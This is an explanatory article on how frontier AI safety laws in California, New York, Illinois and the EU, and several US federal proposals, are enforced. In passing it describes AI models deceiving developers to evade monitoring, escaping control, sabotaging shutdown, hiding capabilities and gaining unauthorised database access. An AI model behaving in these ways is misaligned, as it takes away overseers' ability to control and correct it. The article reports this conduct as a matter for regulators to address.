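# Enforcing AI safety laws: who polices frontier developers and with what powers

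## What frontier AI laws require and what enforcing them involves

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place safety duties on the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and the European Union regulates the same companies through part of its broader AI Act. Legislators wrote these rules with rare but very large harms in mind, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developer can no longer control. The laws impose similar duties but enforce them differently. In the American states, the attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer, can investigate companies and sue on the public's behalf if they break their safety promises. In Europe, a regulator can fine companies that do so and can also call for the model's withdrawal.

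### Which companies the laws cover

The three state laws share their main definitions, which started in California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The enacted text, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training. A foundation model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so a company can cross the threshold by improving a model that started below it, according to a law firm's briefing, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

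The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In its comparison *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG says that only a few companies may currently meet both thresholds, but that the number could grow quickly by 2030.

Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but the civil penalty clauses in California's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the amended New York act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but owe no penalty under those clauses.

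Fixed thresholds also become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. Among other things, it must consider whether a company can tell before training starts if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department can recommend changes, but they take effect only if the state legislature adopts them.

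The EU's rules are broader than the American state laws. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the EU's computing threshold is lower than the American ones and that European officials can also designate smaller models individually. The European rules also cover harms that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

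### What those companies must do

CSIS compared nine sets of rules: six state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a legislative proposal from the AI company Anthropic. All nine require a developer to assess the dangers of its models, take steps to reduce those dangers, describe its approach in a written safety framework, and publish the framework, at least in redacted form.

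The state laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Providing information that anyone could have found elsewhere does not count.

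The scheme centres on the safety framework, in which a large frontier developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally. The state laws set no standard for how safe a model must be. They require each company to write its own promises, publish them and keep them. An enforcer therefore has to read each company's framework closely, and a vaguely worded promise is hard to break. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

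Frontier developers must issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Separately, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

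Frontier developers must then tell the government when something goes wrong. The state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk actually materialises
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

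Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed, so a theft of model weights that injured nobody would not by itself have to be reported. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

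No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

Whistleblower protection varies more between states. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish or silence employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. This protection covers staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, although general whistleblower law can protect others. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's original act had a similar section, but Cooley notes that the amended version dropped it.

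The EU imposes similar duties on providers of the riskiest models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), another law firm's briefing, lists evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity. All providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, and maintain a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

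### Five choices in enforcement

Two legislatures can copy the same duties and still produce very different laws, because enforcement involves at least five separate decisions.

1. Who enforces the law. In California only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, whereas the EU relies on the European Commission's AI Office, a specialised regulator (a standing body whose staff supervise one industry).
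2. How the enforcer gets information. Illinois officials will receive incident reports from developers, while the Commission can also demand documents and access to the model itself.
3. What sanctions the enforcer has. New York's attorney general will be able to seek a civil penalty, a sum that a company pays the government without a criminal conviction, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
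4. Whether outsiders must check compliance. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as the first such state mandate.
5. Who else may sue. A private right of action lets private persons go to court over a violation, and New York's act states that it creates none.

In the American states, one body collects the reports and another brings the lawsuits. California developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. New York has set up a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois uses its emergency management agency, and its attorney general also receives incident reports. The New York and Illinois agencies can themselves fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement. For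 more serious violations, the attorney general has to go to court.

Information may matter more than the size of the penalty, because officials cannot punish violations they don't know about. SB 53 gives California's officials no special power to inspect a model, so they depend on what developers publish and report, what employees and the public tell them, and the attorney general's ordinary investigative powers.

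California employees who suffer retaliation can sue their employer under SB 53. The statute gives people injured by a model no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights, so they could still sue for ordinary negligence.

### Acting before harm and acting after it

Acting before harm means inspecting a model or a company's safeguards before anything has gone wrong, and ordering changes or a halt if the inspection finds a danger. The EU has powers of this sort. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine under *Article 101*. If the Commission's staff tested a new model and found that it gave real help with nerve agents, they could press for its withdrawal before anyone had used it that way.

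Acting after harm means making the company pay penalties to the government or damages to the people injured. The prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful in advance, but it does so only to the extent that they expect someone to find out and expect the amount to be large enough to matter to them.

The American state laws fall somewhere in between. An attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that publishes no safety framework, or ignores the one it has, even if nobody has come to harm. But a penalty does require a violation, and none of the three statutes expressly empowers an official to halt a dangerous model whose developer has followed the rules. New York's original act came closest. It barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment removed that ban. The amended act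 bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The contents the act specifies for that statement are company names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a safety licence.

Officials who act early must judge a danger that has not appeared yet, and they may keep a harmless product off the market. If they wait until harm occurs, people may die, which compensation cannot undo, or the damage may exceed what the company can pay.

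### How the laws arrived

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, an earlier and stricter frontier AI bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on January 1, 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on condition that lawmakers amend it.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act, much closer to California's law, with effect from January 1, 2027.
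- July 6, 2026: Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signs SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also with effect from January 1, 2027.
- August 2, 2026: the European Commission gains its powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models.

A late revision of the AI Act left the August 2026 start for general-purpose models in place, as Wilson Sonsini confirms, but postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU's member states adopted the revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on June 29, 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). Providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

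Earlier bills required more than the laws that passed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo annual audits, with penalties tied to the cost of the computing power used in training. The first version of RAISE also required audits and set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed while laws close to existing industry practice passed. That is broadly right, but Illinois is a partial exception because its legislature enacted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped.

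California's law and the EU's powers are already in force, and the New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois delays its safety framework duty and its audits until 2028. The four compare as follows on the five choices.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney general; emergency services office receives reports | Attorney general; new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; emergency management agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |
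| How the enforcer gets information | Published documents, incident reports (15 days), whistleblowers | Published documents, incident reports (72 hours), ownership filings | As in New York, plus audit reports and whistleblowers | Incident reports, demands for documents, access to models |
| Main sanctions | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for missing filings | Same amounts as New York | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
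| Mandatory outside check | None | None | Annual independent audit from 2028 | None in the AI Act itself |
| Who else may sue | Employees, over retaliation | No private right of action under the act | No private right of action under the act | Depends on other EU and national law |

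## The case for disclosure duties enforced by an attorney general

California's SB 53 is the lightest of the enacted designs. Companies write and publish their own safety rules, and the attorney general can sue the large ones that break those rules or lie about them. New York also lets its Department of Financial Services write further rules and charges large developers for the cost of the office, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois added audits. SB 53 includes none of these measures. Its defenders, including the AI company Anthropic and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, see it as a sensible first step while much about the risks remains uncertain.

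### What the attorney general can sue over

The penalty clause, section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, is two sentences long. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish or send a required document in compliant form
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its safety framework
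- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so nobody else can collect it if that office decides not to act. The act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company skipped a promised test on three models, the attorney general could argue for three violations and the company for one. Even the $3 million maximum for three violations might not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

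To sue a developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, the attorney general must prove that the incident took place, and all but one kind involve actual harm. The other violations do not depend on harm, and the attorney general can often prove them without showing that the model was dangerous. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and the company then releases one without the tests. The attorney general would need the published promise and evidence that the tests never took place. Lawyers can bring that case without judging whether the model could help someone make a weapon, so a general law office could plausibly enforce these duties.

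A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that competently tested a model and reported that the model could not help with nerve agents would probably be safe if the report later proved wrong. Its defence would be weaker if it sincerely believed this but had never checked. The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a developer that breaks its own framework by honest mistake.

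SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for monetary penalties. The law does not expressly let the attorney general seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) against a developer, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed a year earlier, which would have given the attorney general much more power. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later violation at 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The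 attorney general could also have sought injunctions, damages and punitive damages.

The bill's drafters changed their plan for a state oversight body. An earlier amended text, *CA SB1047*, would have required developers to report safety incidents to a new Frontier Model Division. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis then proposed placing that division under a Board of Frontier Models. The version that passed sent incident reports to the attorney general instead, but kept a nine-member board, including experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The board's main role was to approve the state's rules on which models the law covered. The bill was vetoed, and SB 53 did not bring the board back.

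Newsom explained his decision in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), parts of which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in its September analysis, *SB 53* (2025). In those passages, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and could keep pace with them. But he agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, and wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". In the reprinted passages, he did not object to the size of the penalties or to audits.

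SB 53 only partly addresses this. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, so Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models applies to it at least as strongly. The main change was in how much the state would require of the companies covered.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published that June, summed up their principles as "trust but verify". Wiener presented SB 53 as carrying out their recommendations, and in July he agreed to amendments that made it tougher. The amendments, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), included yearly audits from 2030 and a scale of penalties. Most of the new enforcement provisions were removed in September. The committee wrote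 that the cuts were meant to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law had been weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |
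| Unknowing paperwork failure that endangers nobody | No set penalty | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | Up to $1 million, no grace period |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Detail required in the safety framework | Enough for a third party to check compliance | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
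| Who can change which companies are covered | A state agency, with the board's approval | Attorney general | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |

The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected only companies that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe more than once. The July text already capped the penalty for a first offence of that kind at $1 million. For the least serious violations, the maximum rose a hundredfold, from $10,000 to $1 million. Under the July text, a company that unknowingly missed a filing deadline and endangered nobody would have faced at most $10,000, and could have avoided any penalty by filing within 30 days.

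Three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) therefore still objected in September. In a joint letter that the committee printed, they called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Their reading of the text is fair, but the act ties the amount to severity, and a court would be unlikely to impose anything near the maximum for a late form.

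The other September cuts probably matter more, because they reduced what the attorney general is likely to find out. An auditor would have checked each year whether the company had kept to its framework, and would have sent the attorney general a summary. Contractors, including people hired to test a model by attacking it, lost the whistleblower protection that the July text gave them. Developers would also have had to report any theft of model weights, and the first time a model reached a danger threshold in their own framework. The enacted law requires these reports only if the event meets one of its narrower definitions.

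The committee called SB 53's final enforcement scheme "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. That is true of the size of the penalties and the orders a court can issue. But SB 53 reaches further in one respect, because it penalizes a developer for breaking a promise even without harm or an imminent threat, one of which SB 1047 required for its penalties based on training cost.

### Why start with disclosure

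Defenders of SB 53 argue that AI changes quickly, which makes it hard to require particular safety tests by law. Legislators would have to know which tests identify a dangerous model, and the answer may change before the law takes effect. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, while acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. They would let the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them. A developer can then adopt a better test as soon as one exists.

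Anthropic made a similar argument in its letter supporting the bill, praising disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That description is a little unfair to SB 1047. The bill did require every developer to be able to shut its models down, but it let developers choose their own safety tests, subject to a duty to take reasonable care.

The argument from speed is a good argument about what the rules should contain, but it doesn't show that the state should have weak powers to check whether companies follow them. An inspector could hold a company to a framework that the company wrote itself and could rewrite next month. Someone could accept everything Carnegie's researchers say about premature rules and still want audits or inspections.

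Disclosure is also meant to give lawmakers the knowledge they will need for later laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models, so the state should make them share what they know. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

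How much they will learn is unclear. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since become real, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Yet many such episodes could go unreported under SB 53, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires that harm has already occurred. A law designed to gather evidence ought to collect these warnings. The Carnegie researchers themselves say that California must ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

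The trade groups worried instead that the state would collect too much, and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The act limits access to officials who need the information and exempts the summaries from public records requests. It also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety protocol on request, but SB 53 grants no such right.

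A third argument is that SB 53 makes voluntary promises binding. Before the law existed, several large developers had published safety frameworks, which they could abandon whenever a competitor got ahead. Anthropic warned that, without a law, companies would face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a commitment and then ignores it risks a lawsuit. Outsiders can also compare the commitment with what the company does, as the watchdog group the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of a violation.

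This is probably the strongest of the arguments, but the protection is partial because SB 53 does not stop a developer from lowering its standards, as long as it does so publicly.

Finally, the act puts little burden on smaller firms. A start-up below the computing threshold has no duties under the act's disclosure rules, and one above it with modest revenue is exempt from the heavier duties. The burden is small even for large companies. In a letter that the committee printed in July, the bill's sponsors wrote that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This helps explain why a frontier developer could support the bill. It also limits what the law can achieve, because a company that already meets every requirement doesn't have to change anything unless it was planning to stop meeting them.

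The trade groups opposed the exemption for smaller firms, and they could quote Newsom's experts in support. The experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build powerful and risky models. The California Legislature conceded in the act's findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

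Many of the people making the case for SB 53 have ties to the companies it regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group and co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. Another co-author has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. The Carnegie report discloses these moves and says that all three worked on it before moving. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, but the arguments favour companies that have an obvious interest in lighter rules.

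### Whether a company can break a vague promise

A law that punishes companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves gives them a reason to promise very little. One developer's framework might commit it to having two outside laboratories test, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. Another's might say that the developer consults external experts where appropriate. The attorney general could easily prove a violation of the first but might never prove one of the second, so the more careful company takes on the greater legal risk.

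The drafting history strengthens this objection. SB 1047 required a protocol objective and specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The July version of SB 53 required "specific detail" and would have made auditors identify any passage too unclear to check. Legislators removed both safeguards in September. The remaining duty is to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, such as its danger thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. The committee read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, which suggests that a developer might comply by admitting it does very little.

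Defenders can reply that the attorney general does not have to rely on the framework's wording alone. A large developer must publish a "compliant" document, so publishing one that skips a topic, or covers it with an empty phrase, might itself violate the act. Courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would support this argument. No court has yet settled how much detail is enough.

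The better reply is that even a large developer with a vague framework must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments in its transparency report on each model. These results are factual claims about particular tests. If a company reported that a model had passed an assessment it had failed, the attorney general could sue over the false statement, and a vague framework would be no defence. The objection therefore succeeds against the duty to follow the framework but largely fails against the duty to be honest, which makes SB 53 better suited to catching a company that lies about its precautions than one that takes too few.

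Publicity may put further pressure on developers, since customers, journalists and rival companies can all see whose framework is thin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says disclosure could start a "race to the top" in safety practices if it is combined with third-party verification. It also calls third-party risk assessment essential because developers cannot fully understand the risks on their own. Critics can fairly say that SB 53 follows the report more closely on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose.

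Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has choices to make, including how detailed frameworks should be. SB 53 gives no agency the power to settle that question by regulation. The Office of Emergency Services can write rules only to accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of the state's. A stricter standard would have to come from a new statute or from a court in a case the attorney general chose to bring.

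Even a precise promise protects nobody if no one notices when the company breaks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

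## The case for a specialised regulator that can inspect and halt

An attorney general polices many industries and usually investigates a company only after somebody complains. Supporters of a specialised regulator want an office that monitors frontier developers all the time, understands their models, and can stop a dangerous release before anyone gets hurt. New York has created such an office but has not given it the power to halt a model. Bills in Congress and in New York would add that power, and the European Commission already has a version of it.

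An imaginary case helps to tell these designs apart. Suppose a developer with billions of dollars in revenue has announced that it will release a model on Thursday, and a competitor is about to release something similar. On Tuesday, the developer's own tests show that the model gives users serious help, unavailable elsewhere, towards making a biological weapon.

### What a regulator has that a prosecutor lacks

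A regulator can often add detail to a statute that a prosecutor must apply as written. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says the new office may write rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting duties, such as making companies send it their safety frameworks or supply more information after an incident. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have an official set minimum requirements for every framework. That would deal with much of the vagueness problem in California, where no agency can decide how specific a company's promises must be.

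Routine registration and filings are also useful. A large developer in New York must keep its registration current and submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use. An official who has read four consecutive summaries can notice that a test is missing from the latest one, while a prosecutor who first opens the company's papers after a complaint has nothing to compare them with.

A specialised regulator can pay for permanent staff with fees like those New York charges its large developers. An attorney general can hire experts for a lawsuit, but the office tends to lose their knowledge when the case ends.

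The power to give orders before harm occurs is the controversial part, and a legislature can grant all the other powers without it.

### New York's office and the bill to strengthen it

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened registration ahead of the January 1, 2027 deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17. DIGIT can penalise companies only over registration and fees, so any other case depends on James's office. DIGIT must consider sending her incident reports, but it doesn't have to send them.

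Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that putting the office inside a financial regulator would let states use an existing financial-regulatory platform to exchange confidential safety reports securely.

The same amendments that created the office also removed the original act's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

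New York's law would do little about the Thursday launch. The 72-hour reporting rule doesn't apply, because a bad test result is not a critical safety incident when nobody has died or been injured and the model has not deceived its developer. The company must summarise the result in the transparency report it publishes with the model, so DIGIT might first learn of the danger from the company's website on Thursday. The act gives neither DIGIT nor the attorney general an express power to stop the release. If the company had promised in its framework to hold back such a model, the attorney general could sue for a penalty afterwards. If it had made no such promise and reported the result honestly, it may not have violated the act.

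DIGIT could improve on this by requiring companies to report dangerous test results at once. The clause on extra reporting seems to allow such a rule, but it would be much harder to read the clause as letting DIGIT veto a release.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a stronger bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October 2026. It would cover frontier developers that spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, even if they have not released a product. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* that these companies would have to tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research is automated. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. Examiners licensed by the state would assess their safety practices.

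A senior officer would have to certify each company's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. An executive who signs a statement that leaves out an alarming test would find it harder to claim later that nobody mentioned it.

RAISE Act 2.0 splits the power to intervene between DIGIT and the attorney general. DIGIT could limit the computing resources a company uses for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Training a stronger model takes a lot of computing, so a limit could slow a company down before a dangerous model exists. However, much of that computing takes place outside New York, and companies would probably challenge the state's right to restrict it. The attorney general could halt a dangerous activity, including the deployment of a model in New York, only with a court order.

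Under this bill, the company would have to report Tuesday's result if it amounted to a significant increase in risk, but it could take 72 hours and report on Friday, a day after the launch. Limits on training compute would not help, because the company has already trained the model. Even if the attorney general heard in time, she would need to persuade a judge by Thursday, and an order restricting deployment in New York would leave the model available elsewhere.

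### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on July 23.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, register large developers, review their incident reports, and license outside organisations to assess the largest ones. Any unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if no one was injured, which would close a gap in the state laws. The under secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds that determine which companies the act covers, so if dangerous models became cheaper to build, Congress would have to pass another law to cover the companies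 building them.

The commerce secretary would hold the power to halt and would have to consult the under secretary, but would not need their agreement. An order could go through four stages.

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days.
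2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

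An order would normally also cover later versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by slightly changing the model and renaming it. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, would conduct the second-stage hearing, so the company would first be appealing to the department that issued the order. No court could review a provisional order until there was a final order, except on a constitutional claim against the act or the secretary's authority. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company might never get a ruling on whether the order was justified.

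Whether the secretary could stop the Thursday launch depends partly on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk, as in the state laws, need only be foreseeable and material. On that wording, the secretary would have to show that the release was about to create the risk, but not that a terrorist was waiting to use the model. The company would surely argue that "imminent" means more than this, and a court might agree.

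The warning could still come too late, because a dangerous test result is not a critical safety incident under this bill either. An outside organisation that assesses a very large developer must tell the secretary when it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. But it first has to learn of the test and reach its own conclusion. If it warned the secretary on Wednesday, a provisional order could stop the launch that day.

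### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a draft bill with a narrower power to halt. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report on its contents. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm, on the same scale as in the state laws, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. On this description, the power would not cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas, although the state laws and the FRONTIER Act both cover chemical weapons.

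Developers would also have to test their models, report major safety incidents to the department and protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The company's own test on Tuesday would not trigger that deadline. If the department did find out, its lawyers would have to win a court order before Thursday. A judge can act that quickly in an emergency, but the lawyers would need strong technical evidence almost immediately.

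### Approval before release, and shutdown afterwards

The designs so far leave a company free to release a model unless somebody intervenes. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would reverse this. Under her framework, set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write safety standards. A company could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met them. The Thursday launch would have to wait until the company had fixed the problem and passed its audit, and officials would not have to prove an emergency. Safe models would have to wait for their audits too, and the wait could be long if auditors were scarce.

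An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced models before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience in national security research.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, deals mainly with models that have escaped human control. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its capabilities, or causing at least 10 deaths through unintended conduct. Officials could start with a limited order, such as disabling one capability, and could inspect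 the company's premises to check compliance. These triggers would probably not cover the Thursday launch, because a model that helps a user build a weapon as asked is still under human control.

### The European Commission's powers

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act set out the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Office carries out most of this work. The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by alerting the office to a danger.

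The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

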